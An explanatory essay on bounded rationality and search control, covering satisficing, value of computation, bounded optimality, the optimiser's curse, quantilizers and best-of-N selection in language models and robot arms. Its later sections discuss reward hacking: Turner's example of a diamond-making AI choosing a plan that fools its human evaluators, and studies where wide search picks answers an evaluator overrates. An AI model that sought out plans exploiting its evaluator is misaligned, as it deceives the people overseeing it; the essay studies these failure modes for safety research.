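The robot could use a second search to decide how long to look for a route. This search would compare limits of half a second, one second and two seconds by estimating how good a route each would produce. But the second search takes time too, so it needs its own limit, and the robot would need a third search to choose that limit. If every search needs another to set its limit, the robot never starts looking for a route.

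### The regress

Savage, whose theory of rational choice requires people to consider the consequences before they act, knew about this problem by 1954. He suspected that treating calculation as another act to decide on would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". In 1967 he returned to it with the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Under his theory, that person must work out the digit, even if the work costs more than the prize.

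Conlisk's *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996) writes the regress as a series of problems: P, F(P), F²(P) and so on. P is the original problem, such as finding the fastest route. F(P) also takes into account the effort of thinking about P, so solving it includes deciding how much effort to put into finding the route. F²(P) adds the effort of thinking about F(P).

Most economic models deal only with P. The few that deal with F(P) often assume that the agent solves it perfectly, and so thinks until another minute of thought is no longer likely to be worth it. Conlisk asks why an agent that can't solve P should be able to solve F(P), which is often more complicated. An agent that faces similar problems repeatedly might gradually learn the right amount of effort, but only if that amount stays the same from one problem to the next. He concludes that something other than optimisation, such as learning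 or adaptation, seems necessary to end the series. For practical purposes, he advises economists to ignore everything beyond F(P).

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) defends the idea that a limited agent chooses optimally. In Lipman's example, an agent can take $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent can read the number, so it has all the information it needs, but it doesn't know what that information implies. Lipman treats this as ordinary uncertainty about whether the number is prime.

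The agent now has more than two options, because it can test the number on a computer before choosing. If it doesn't know how long the test will take, it can first buy a book of algorithms, but then it doesn't know whether the book is good. Each option brings new uncertainty, which the agent has further options for resolving.

Lipman asks whether this list of options can ever be complete. Adding levels forever is generally not enough, because a procedure that uses one computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on, doesn't belong to any finite level. But he proves that the list becomes complete if the construction continues beyond the ordinary infinite sequence, using the transfinite numbers of set theory. The agent then picks whichever option it perceives as best, and there is no further choice to explain.

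This shows that economists don't contradict themselves when they describe a limited agent as choosing optimally. It doesn't show how to build such an agent, because the proof provides no method for constructing the list, and the economist, not the agent, works through the infinite series. The agent's perceptions are also an input to the model, and Lipman describes them as a "gut-level" view that the agent has before it computes anything.

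In a real agent, the chain of searches over how long to search has to end in something that isn't a search, such as a timer, a habit or a hunch. An agent therefore can't optimise everything including its own thinking, but it can still optimise everything except when to stop. In a chess program, for example, the search still makes nearly every decision. The need for a stopping rule is thus only a small point in favour of a non-optimising outer layer.

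### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon wanted a more realistic picture of how people and firms decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory knows all its options, foresees all their consequences, and can solve the resulting optimisation problem. Simon's alternative was satisficing. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes a satisficing agent as one that deliberates until it finds a solution that meets a preset "aspiration level".

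Suppose the robot's aspiration level is a route of 30 minutes or less. It checks routes in whatever order they come up and takes the first one that qualifies. It doesn't need a complete list of routes, and it never has to find out which is best. (Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top few per cent of options, also stop short of the best, but they do so to limit the harm from a faulty evaluator.)

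Something has to set the aspiration level. If it is 15 minutes and no route is that fast, the robot will search for ever. If it is an hour, the robot may accept a terrible route. A simple rule could set the level, such as using the time the same trip took last week, and the regress would end with that rule.

The statistician I. J. Good kept optimisation and extended it to thinking. Russell and Subramanian quote his definition of "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". On their reading, a type II chess program would carry out whichever sequence of calculations, among those that finish in time, leads to the best move. This defines F(P) clearly, but the agent still has to solve it, and working out which sequence is best may take longer than choosing a move. Good's own proposal for chess was simple and nearly practical, but far from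 optimal.

### What a computation is worth

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed Good's idea into a way of controlling search, and tried it on the board game Othello. Their method is based on the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computing. The agent stops searching when no computation has a positive value.

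Suppose route A takes 30 minutes, while route B takes 26 or 38 with equal chance, depending on how busy the lift is. B averages 32 minutes, so if the robot has to choose now, it should take A. If it first works out how long B will take, it will choose B at 26 minutes half the time and A at 30 minutes the other half, for an average of 28. The calculation therefore saves two minutes of travel on average, and the robot should do it only if it takes less time than that. If the calculation takes 30 seconds, the robot saves 1.5 minutes overall on average.

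Information is useful only if it might change the decision. If B took either 31 or 38 minutes, the robot would choose A in both cases, so calculating which would be useless even if it were instant. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that an agent that always does the most informative computation can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the value available. For example, the robot might learn a lot by calculating the time for a route that takes between 40 and 90 minutes, and still take route A.

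The value of a computation is harder to work out when it depends on what the agent does next. A common shortcut is to assume that the agent will act right after the next computation, but this can fail badly. Suppose route A takes 30 minutes, and route B goes through two doors, each of which is open half the time. Route B takes 24 minutes if both doors are open and 38 otherwise. Checking one door can't change the decision, because even if it is open, B still averages 31 minutes. A robot using the shortcut therefore won't check either door. But if it checks the second door whenever the first is open, it will find both open a quarter of the time and save six minutes, or 90 seconds on average. If each check takes 30 seconds, the robot spends an average of 45 seconds checking, so it still saves 45 seconds overall.

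In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove that the one-step shortcut can stop too early but never continues when the best policy would stop. They also prove an upper limit on the average number of computations the best policy performs. If perfect information is worth two minutes and each computation takes six seconds, that average is at most 20.

On a particular occasion, though, the best policy may spend more time on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, but the agent doesn't know which. It can simulate the second option to learn more. If it gets one success and one failure, it is as uncertain as when it started. The time already spent can't be recovered, so if a simulation was worthwhile at the start, another is worthwhile now.

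The best order for checking options can depend on the value of an option the agent isn't checking. In another example from Hay and colleagues, the first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. Checking either uncertain option subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. If the third option is very bad, the agent should check the first, because it will take the second anyway unless the first turns out to be worth 1.5. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should start with the second, because it would switch to the third if the second turned out to be worth 0.25. So an agent can't always find the best order by scoring each option separately.

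Some programs choose moves in Go by simulating games. A popular method for choosing which move to simulate next comes from the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines, where every pull costs money. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so the method too rarely examines moves that look poor. Hay and colleagues designed rules based on the value of computation, and these rules did better in Go.

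Choosing computations by their value doesn't end the regress by itself. Tuisov gives equations for the best choice of computations, but notes that solving them is generally as hard as solving the original search problem. A designer can sometimes solve them in advance, though. Hay and colleagues analyse an agent that chooses between an option with a known chance of success and one with an unknown chance. If each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by a hundredth of the value of a success, the best policy runs at most 22 simulations, and a designer can calculate the whole policy before the agent starts.

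A designer can also use a simplified version of the equations. Tuisov shows that, under certain assumptions about the errors in the estimates, the equations lead to weighted A*. This variant of A* multiplies the estimated remaining distance by a fixed weight before adding it to the distance covered so far. A program can follow this rule without reasoning about its own reasoning.

### Is satisficing just optimisation with costs?

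If thinking uses time and other resources, a sensible optimiser will also settle for an option that is good enough. So critics can object that satisficing is just optimisation that takes those resources into account, rather than an alternative to it.

An example shows why this is plausible. Suppose the robot can check any number of routes, travel times are spread evenly between 20 and 40 minutes, and each check takes 24 seconds. The robot chooses the first route that meets its aspiration level.

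| Aspiration level | Average number of checks | Time spent checking | Average route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 minutes | 20 | 8 min | 20.5 min | 28.5 min |
| 24 minutes | 5 | 2 min | 22 min | 24 min |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 0.8 min | 25 min | 25.8 min |
| 40 minutes | 1 | 0.4 min | 30 min | 30.4 min |

The best level is 24 minutes, and no other stopping rule does better. A satisficing robot with this level behaves exactly like an optimiser that counts its thinking time.

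The usual reply is that accounting for the time spent searching also takes computation. To arrive at 24 minutes, the robot has to know how route times are distributed and how long a check takes, and then do the calculation. Suppose it has been using 30 minutes out of habit. Switching to 24 would save 1.8 minutes per trip, so a three-minute calculation isn't worth doing for a single trip. But the robot can't know how much it would save until it has done the calculation. Estimating the saving first would require another calculation, which starts the regress.

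The reply is right about what happens inside the agent. An observer who knows all the numbers can describe the robot as an optimiser that takes checking time into account, but the robot only compares each route with a fixed number. The objection is still right that some levels are much better than others. A robot with a level of 21 minutes wastes eight minutes on checking, so a satisficing agent that does well must have got a sensible level from experience or its designer.

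The level doesn't have to be exact. With any level between 23 and 25 minutes, the robot loses at most ten seconds compared with the best level. This supports Conlisk's advice to ignore F²(P), because an agent with a roughly suitable rule would gain little by refining it.

Philosophers have also considered what the regress means for rationality. Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* discusses the regress, among other topics, in questioning whether optimising is always rational. Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) reviews two responses. One weakens the standards that a rational agent has to meet. The other judges behaviour by the deliberation that produced it, so a robot that thinks for a sensible length of time and then takes a slow route has done nothing irrational.

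### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid asking the agent to optimise its own thinking. They ask which program the designer should install. A program is bounded-optimal if it does at least as well as any other program that could run on the same machine:

*l*\* = argmax over *l* in L_M of V(*l*, M, **E**)

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and V is the expected utility of running program *l* on M in the environments **E**.

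A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold about 2^67,000,000 different programs, only some of which play legal chess. At least one of these has the best expected results under tournament rules, which makes it bounded-optimal. The definition doesn't need a separate penalty for computing time, because a program that runs for too long loses on time. The utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the program need not represent it.

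Their main example is a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. It jams if it hasn't dealt with one letter before the next arrives. Suppose the designer has three recognisers, which take two, five and seven seconds and have quality scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after six seconds, the best program runs the five-second recogniser. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds, the machine can run the two-second recogniser and then the five-second one, for an average score of 0.25. No other combination does better. Running only the most accurate recogniser scores 0.21, because it often doesn't finish.

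The designer does all the optimising here. The sorter works through a short list and uses the best answer it has when the next letter arrives. Its outer layer is a fixed rule, which is provably the best the machine can do with these recognisers.

If the designer doesn't know how much time there will be, the sorter can run a program suited to a one-second deadline, then programs for two, four and eight seconds, and so on. In this simple setting, running this sequence on a machine four times as fast works at least as well as running a program made for the actual deadlines on the original machine. If there is no deadline but each second of delay makes the result less valuable, the program also needs a rule for when to stop, so Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level. The agent then satisfices, using a level the designer found by optimising.

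This moves the regress to the designer but doesn't end it. Finding the best chess program among 2^67,000,000 is a far larger search than choosing a move, and the designer also has to stop somewhere. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for all but simple agents. They suggest a weaker standard, under which a program is acceptable if, on a machine faster by a constant factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine. Moving the problem to the designer still helps if the agent uses the program often enough before conditions change, as with a trained policy.

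Bounded optimality also doesn't imply that either kind of outer layer is better in general. For some machines and environments, the best program may well be a search over a coarse model of everything.

Recent work on resource-rational planning, which studies how an agent should plan with limited time and computing power, uses learning to do much of what a designer would otherwise do by hand. It treats thinking as a Markov decision process in which the states are the agent's beliefs and each action is either a computation or stopping. A policy for this process determines what to think about next and when to act. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) treats such policies as descriptions of strategies people could use.

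*Learning to select computations* trains a policy of this kind, which controls the agent's searches without being a search itself. The information from thinking is worth at least the one-step shortcut's estimate and at most the value of perfect information. For the route with two doors, that is between zero and 90 seconds. The agent learns from practice how to make an estimate within this range. It came close to the best possible performance in tests on when to stop, how to divide effort between options, and how to plan, although the test problems were small compared with planning a day.

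### Pollock's case against optimal plans

The sorting machine's designer can choose a program in advance because every letter poses the same kind of problem. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock considers agents that keep facing new problems, such as a rover exploring a strange planet. He argues that these agents can't find optimal plans, and that usually no optimal plan exists.

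His argument starts from the point that an agent has to choose whole plans, not single actions. Suppose someone has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Moving both at once might damage the springs, but it may still be worth more than any other single trip. Two separate trips would be better, but an agent that compared only single trips would choose neither of them.

Choosing the plan with the highest expected utility leads to another problem. An office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and delivering it to office 1 is slightly better. But delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery is worth more than just delivering it to office 1. Adding a recharge to the plan for office 1 makes that plan better again, and adding another useful errand to the plan for office 2 reverses the order once more. If the robot can accept a plan only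 when no other plan is worth more, it can never accept one.

The robot could limit its comparisons to "universal" plans, which cover everything it will do for the rest of its existence and so leave nothing to add. But even an agent that recognises only 300 yes-or-no facts would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) situations.

The argument that no optimal plan exists is less convincing than the argument that agents can't find one. If the delivery robot compares only plans that cover the whole working day, it can't improve one by adding an errand at the end. With a limited number of actions, at least one plan must be at least as good as every other. Pollock accepts that optimisation makes sense for what he calls toy problems, which have short horizons and few actions, and he thinks it might work for a mail-delivery robot. A coarse model with a fixed horizon can turn a large problem into a toy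 one, but something has to choose the model and the horizon.

An optimal plan is also sometimes easier to find than the number of situations suggests. In one of Pollock's puzzles, 300 blocks sit on a table, and each has a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. The player gets $100 for every block removed, pays $2 per push, and has 300 turns. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only one time in ten. Between turns, the player can pay $1 to see which blocks are left. Everyone Pollock asked quickly found the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look. None of the automatic planners he had surveyed could solve the puzzle, which has more than 10⁷⁴⁴ possible states of knowledge.

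### Improving one master plan

Pollock's alternative is "locally global planning". The agent has a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. The master plan says nothing about most situations, so it is far smaller than a universal plan. Thirty plans of ten steps each produce 300 instructions. The agent starts with an empty plan and keeps trying to improve it:

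```
master plan = do nothing
repeat:
    think of a change to the master plan
    if the change raises the plan's expected utility:
        make the change
```

A change can remove some plans and add others. If a robot truck plans to buy fuel at one station and then discovers a cheaper station, it has to drop the old plan when it adopts the new one, because it can fill its tank only once. The gold and silver example requires a larger change that removes the plan for one trip and adds plans for two.

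The agent doesn't have to finish planning before it acts. It follows the master plan as it stands when the time to act comes. Pollock contrasts this with satisficing, in which an agent stops looking once it finds a good enough plan. His agent replaces a good plan whenever it finds a better one. It will also adopt a poor plan if the only alternative is to do nothing, whereas a satisficing agent would reject any plan below its aspiration level.

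This agent is a local optimiser rather than a global one. Its outer loop keeps any change that raises a single overall score, like the robot that kept swapping errands as long as the day got shorter, but it never compares all plans. It can therefore get stuck with a mediocre plan if it never considers the combination of changes that would improve it. It is also less committed to its plans than an agent that uses its intentions to filter out conflicting options, because it will change its plan for any improvement.

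Evaluating a change can take a lot of work, because a new plan may interfere with any of the old ones. Pollock assumes that the values of separate plans usually add up, that the agent can detect the exceptions, and that it can often repair them without starting again. These assumptions are reasonable for plans that have little to do with each other, but less safe for a robot whose errands all use the same battery.

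Pollock's rule also ignores the time spent thinking. It accepts any improvement, even one that saves ten seconds after the robot has spent a minute finding it, and it doesn't determine which changes the robot should consider. He suggests that the agent start from its goals and work backwards, asking what would achieve each one and what would have to be true first. He thinks there might be several good ways to do this, and that the best might depend on the agent's resources and the situation.

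## What wide search does to errors in evaluation

Pollock's agent adopts any change that raises the expected utility of its master plan. In practice it can only compare estimates, so some changes will look like improvements just because an estimate is wrong. A wider search finds more good plans, but also more plans that the agent's evaluator overrates.

### The highest score is usually too high

Suppose an agent estimates the value of several options, with errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, and picks the option with the highest estimate. On average, this option will turn out worse than its estimate, because overestimated options are more likely to come first. This effect is known as the optimiser's curse, after Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*.

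In their simplest example, which the article *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces, three options all have a true value of zero. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With more options, the disappointment grows:

| Number of equally good options | Average overrating of the winner |
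|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

If a robot's estimates of travel time have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one minute, and it compares a million equally fast routes, the one it chooses will look almost five minutes faster than it is, on average. A perfect evaluator could gain that much if the routes' true times varied to the same degree, but here the whole apparent gain is error because the routes are equally fast.

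Most searches fall somewhere in between. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies AI systems that repeatedly select changes to themselves, splits the winner's apparent advantage over the average option into two parts:

real advantage = *h*² × σ × κ

overrating = (1 − *h*²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, κ is the table's figure for the number of options, and *h*² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. Suppose real differences between routes and errors in the estimates both have a standard deviation of one minute. Then *h*² is a half and σ is 1.41 minutes. The best-looking of 100 routes appears 3.5 minutes faster than average but is really 1.8 minutes faster. The best-looking of a million appears 6.9 minutes faster but is really 3.4 minutes faster.

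So the curse doesn't by itself make a wide search harmful. The robot gets only half of what it expected, but it still does better with a million routes than with 100. The overrating also matters less when one option is clearly the best, because that option can rank first without an error in its favour. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this when they corrected some of the figures in their original paper.

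A similar effect can occur even if an agent considers only one change. Suppose a change would make the robot's day a minute longer, and the robot's estimate has a standard error of one minute. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the robot will have overrated it by 1.53 minutes on average. Pollock's agent would adopt the change whenever it looked like an improvement, so if most of the changes it thinks of are harmful, it could adopt a lot of bad ones.

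Efficient algorithms don't avoid the curse either. A route-finder that rules out most routes without examining them still returns the same top-scoring route as an exhaustive search.

### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods to correct the estimates, and describe this as "disciplined skepticism". In the simplest version, the agent moves every score part of the way towards the average:

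corrected score = *m* + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (score − *m*)

Here *m* is the average true value of the options, τ² is the variance of the true values, and σ² is now the variance of the errors alone. If all the options are equally good, τ is zero, every corrected score equals *m*, and the agent expects the winner to be no better than the rest. If the errors vary as much as the true values, the correction halves the winner's apparent advantage, which is correct for the robot's routes.

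When every score has the same typical error, this correction changes what the agent expects but not what it chooses. It can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the true time savings of shortcuts average zero, with a standard deviation of one minute. A familiar shortcut appears to save three minutes, with a standard error of half a minute, and an unfamiliar one appears to save four minutes, with a standard error of two. The corrected savings are 2.4 minutes for the familiar shortcut and 0.8 for the unfamiliar one, so the robot should take the familiar one.

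The agent needs to know how much the options really differ and how large its errors are. For example, if the robot wrongly believes its estimate for the unfamiliar shortcut is as reliable as the other one, it will correct the four minutes to 3.2 and choose the wrong route. The agent can estimate some of this information from the options themselves, using what statisticians call a hierarchical model. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a second paper used the same kind of analysis a year after Smith and Winkler.

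The correction also fails when errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than the bell curve predicts. Suppose one plan in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds 100 points to its score, while ordinary scores rarely go above five. A search over ten plans has a 0.1% chance of including a plan that triggers the bug. A search over a million plans will include about 100 of them, and it will choose one. Halving every score doesn't help, because 50 is still far above the other plans' scores. An agent that knew about the bug could ignore these scores, but then it would already have a better evaluator.

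### Turner's argument against maximising over all plans

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that capable agents shouldn't search over all plans, because the search would defeat whatever evaluator they used. His argument has four steps:

1. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon.
2. No evaluator that anyone could build is accurate for all of them.
3. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of all plans will therefore pick one that its evaluator badly overrates.
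4. An agent that can reason about its own methods will foresee this and won't search that way.

One of his examples is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. Its evaluator simulates a group of very capable people, who study each plan for 5,000 years and write down how many diamonds it would produce. Among the enormous number of plans, one will confuse all of these people into writing down a huge number. The AI will choose that plan, whether or not it leads to any diamonds.

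The first step is simple arithmetic, although an agent that plans in errands instead of minutes has far fewer plans to consider. The second step has exceptions. The delivery robot's search for the best order of errands only adds up distances, so if the distances are right, the order it picks is the shortest. Turner also accepts that nothing can fool an evaluator that gives a point to one plan on a list and zero to everything else, but whoever wrote the list already knew the answer. The second step is very plausible for plans about the real world that the designers couldn't have come up with themselves.

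For the third step to hold, an overrated plan has to score higher than every good plan, and the search has to be able to find it. If errors follow a bell curve of the same width for every plan, a wider search still leads to better plans on average. Turner's case therefore depends on heavy-tailed errors. He has good reason to expect them. People and trained networks are both vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them, and a large enough set of plans contains inputs like these even if nobody designed them. A Bayesian correction may not solve this, because a wide search will favour the plans for which the correction itself is wrong. Capping scores at 1 might let some good plans tie for first place, but Turner expects plenty of bad plans to score 1 too.

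Charles Foster explained the fourth step clearly in a comment on Turner's essay. An agent that maximises over all plans considers what would happen if it carried out each plan, but never what would happen if it chose plans by this method. If it considered that, it would predict that the method would produce a plan that fools its evaluator, and it would look for another method.

This reasoning works only if the agent wants something other than a high score. Turner illustrates the difference with two children. One wants to work hard at school, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave the same way. Then the second child realises that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans involving the gym more highly, so he spends less time on his work and more time in the gym. The first child might misjudge what counts as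 hard work, but he has no reason to look for plans he would misjudge.

The fourth step also leaves open how the agent chooses its method. If it picks the highest-scoring of all possible methods, it needs an evaluator for methods, and a wide search will find the errors in that evaluator too. To avoid this, the agent has to limit its search without using another unrestricted search to choose the limit. This is a better argument for a non-optimising outer layer than the need for a stopping rule, because it still applies when computation is unlimited.

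### Can an agent plan without maximising?

One reader of Turner's essay objected that people will keep building systems that plan as long as planning works, so someone has to work out how to do it safely. Turner agreed that agents need to plan, but he thought maximising an evaluator's output over all plans made the job much harder than necessary, because designers then have to protect the evaluator against every possible plan. He had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks, and he accepted that an agent with bad values would be dangerous however it planned.

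Rohin Shah wasn't convinced that Turner's alternative differed from an ordinary optimiser. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that cares about diamonds. The agent keeps proposing changes to its plan that would increase the number of diamonds its world model predicts. Shah pointed out that both designs rely on some component, either the evaluator or the world model, to detect plans that would fool it.

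Turner answered that the two agents would think of different plans. An agent rewarded in training for high evaluations will learn to suggest things like studying the evaluator, while one rewarded for diamonds will learn to suggest ways of getting diamonds. Shah agreed, but thought that safety would then depend on how the training went, which Turner's argument didn't address. Turner also acknowledged that he couldn't define exactly which designs he was objecting to.

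Shah is right that Turner's program includes a search with an evaluator. Turner's answer is still important because it shifts attention from how an agent scores plans to where the plans come from. An agent that scores five sensible suggestions is much less likely to encounter a plan it wrongly scores highly than an agent that scores every possible plan.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked whether an agent that rules out most plans isn't still maximising over the rest. People already restrict their searches this way, and they still fall for scams and join cults. Turner replied that he usually considers at most three plans, and that the important question is how likely such a small search is to go badly wrong. He added that scams work because other people have optimised them to fool their victims.

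Dai thought this explained only some of the cases, since many crazy ideologies come from people who are sincerely trying to answer hard questions. He also suggested that a very capable AI might have to do as much searching as an entire human society, and so meet as many dangerous ideas. Turner conceded that such ideas might be more common than he had assumed. (Dai's other worry, that agents that don't maximise will lose out to agents that do, is a separate question.)

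Dai's objection is a good one, and it means that restricting the search reduces the risk without eliminating it. How much it reduces the risk depends on how many plans the agent considers, how it generates them, and how large the evaluator's worst errors are.

Another commenter suggested that an agent should choose among plans at random, giving higher-scoring plans a higher probability. Dai replied that if one plan scores far above the rest, the agent will still choose it almost every time. With the usual exponential weights, a plan that scores 20 points more than another is about 500 million times as likely to be chosen.

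### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, proposed in 2015, avoid this problem by limiting how much more likely the agent can make any action than it is under a trusted distribution γ. This distribution could be the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. A quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, such as the top 1% for *q* = 0.01.

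The quantilizer never uses the other actions, and it divides the probabilities of those in the top fraction by *q* so that they add up to one. So if P(*a*) is the probability that it takes action *a*,

P(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*) / *q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be any harm that the utility function leaves out. The agent doesn't need to know what it is, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

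Σ P(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times what it would be if the agent picked actions from γ without looking at their scores. *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by MIRI, the AI safety organisation that employed her, gives example limits of ten times for *q* = 0.1 and 100 times for *q* = 0.01.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans that human couriers would use causes £10,000 of damage, and the rest cause none. The average damage is £1. If the robot's evaluator doesn't count the damage and gives this plan the highest score, a maximiser will choose it every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will choose it at most 1% of the time, so the average damage is at most £100.

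No other method achieves higher expected utility while keeping this guarantee for every possible kind of harm. If some action had a probability above γ(*a*)/*q* and caused all the harm, the expected harm would exceed the limit. So the agent does best by giving the highest-utility actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

The guarantee depends on how safe γ is. If one in 1,000 human plans is a disaster, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 may choose a disaster every time. *When to use quantilization* describes the method's assumption that designers may forget to penalise some failures but shouldn't forget those they often cause themselves. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The expected harm from γ may then already be large but balanced by an equally large expected benefit,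 and the quantilizer might multiply the harm without keeping the benefit.

Repeated decisions are another weakness. If a robot makes two decisions with *q* = 1/8 each, some pairs of actions become 64 times as likely as under γ. This matters if the harm comes from the combination of actions, as with the parcels in front of the fire exit. If the harms from the two decisions just add up, the total is still at most eight times what it would have been under γ.

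Taylor's example is a program that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. Even if the trader never makes any single trade more than twice as likely as a coin flip would, it can make a particular dangerous program 2^1,000,000 times as likely. The agent can keep the original guarantee by quantilizing over whole sequences of decisions, but then it has to plan the entire sequence at once, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

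### Picking the best of many samples

Best-of-*N* sampling from language models is a simple way to test how wide search interacts with errors in evaluation. A model writes *N* answers to the same question, an evaluator scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that as *N* grows, the true quality of the chosen answer first rises and then falls. Theorists have since worked out when this happens.

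Best-of-*N* has a guarantee much like a quantilizer's. The chance of returning a particular answer is at most the chance that it appears among the *N* samples, which is at most *N* times its probability in a single sample. So the expected harm is at most *N* times the expected harm from taking one sample at random. A search over ten plans from a trusted source is therefore fairly safe even with a terrible evaluator. The guarantee gets weaker with every plan the agent adds.

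Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a more detailed limit on how far the chosen answer falls short of a good one. Without constants and a logarithm, it is

shortfall ≤ *C*/*N* + ε√*N*.

Here ε is the evaluator's typical error on the model's answers, on a scale where the best possible score is 1. *C* is smaller the more often the model produces good answers. The first term shrinks as more samples give the model more chances to produce a good answer. The second grows because more samples include more answers that the evaluator overrates. If *C* is 10 and ε is 0.01, the limit is 0.2 with 100 samples, reaches its lowest point of 0.19 at about 160, and rises to 1 with 10,000, where it guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also show that the loss does grow this way for some problems.

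One proposed method stays close to the model's own distribution. It draws samples and accepts each one with a probability that depends on how far its score is above a threshold. As in a quantilizer, this limits how much more likely any answer can become, and the limit doesn't change with the number of samples. In tests on school maths problems, accuracy under best-of-*N* rose and then fell, while accuracy under this method levelled off. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also proposes pessimism about high scores, but uses the fact that real evaluators aren't wrong in the worst possible way.

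In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as the number of samples increases. It may rise or fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They also tested an evaluator that was accurate except on the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where it ranked better answers lower. With about 50 samples or more, choosing at random with a suitable preference for high scores gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring answer. They needed some answers with known true scores to find the right strength of preference.

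The outcome depends on whether right or wrong answers get the most extreme scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-*N* as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow bell curves, and right answers have the higher average. If their scores are also at least as spread out as those of wrong answers, accuracy approaches 100% as *N* grows. If wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy eventually falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

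*N*\* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and *c* and *w* stand for correct and wrong. If right answers score three points higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, this is about 90 samples. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, it is about 66 million. The same search can therefore be harmful with one evaluator and safe in practice with another.

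Yano and colleagues then scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, so a wide enough search could select a wrong one. They also tested a rule that estimates *N*\* from the scores alone and stops sampling at that point. The rule improved accuracy with fewer samples in cases where accuracy would otherwise have fallen, but brought no improvement where accuracy kept rising. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also uses the shape of the upper tail to decide how much a system should trust high scores.

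An evaluator can be accurate on average and still be bad at choosing between answers to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers to one question, the best of which has a quality of 0.90. If the evaluator gives all four the same top score, the system has to choose at random, which yields an average quality of about 0.74. The evaluator may still look accurate overall because it can tell easy questions from hard ones.

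### Robots with a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with simulated robot arms. A trained policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator predicted the next five steps of each, and the robot carried out the sequence with the best combined score for safety and progress. The tasks included putting an apple on a plate and working near human hands.

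They then introduced errors into the simulator that scored the movements. One version misjudged the positions of objects, typically by ten centimetres in each direction. Two others made the arm respond too strongly or too weakly. These are the average results for 60 tasks, with ten attempts at each:

| Simulator used for scoring | Candidates | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
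| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Faulty, average of three | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

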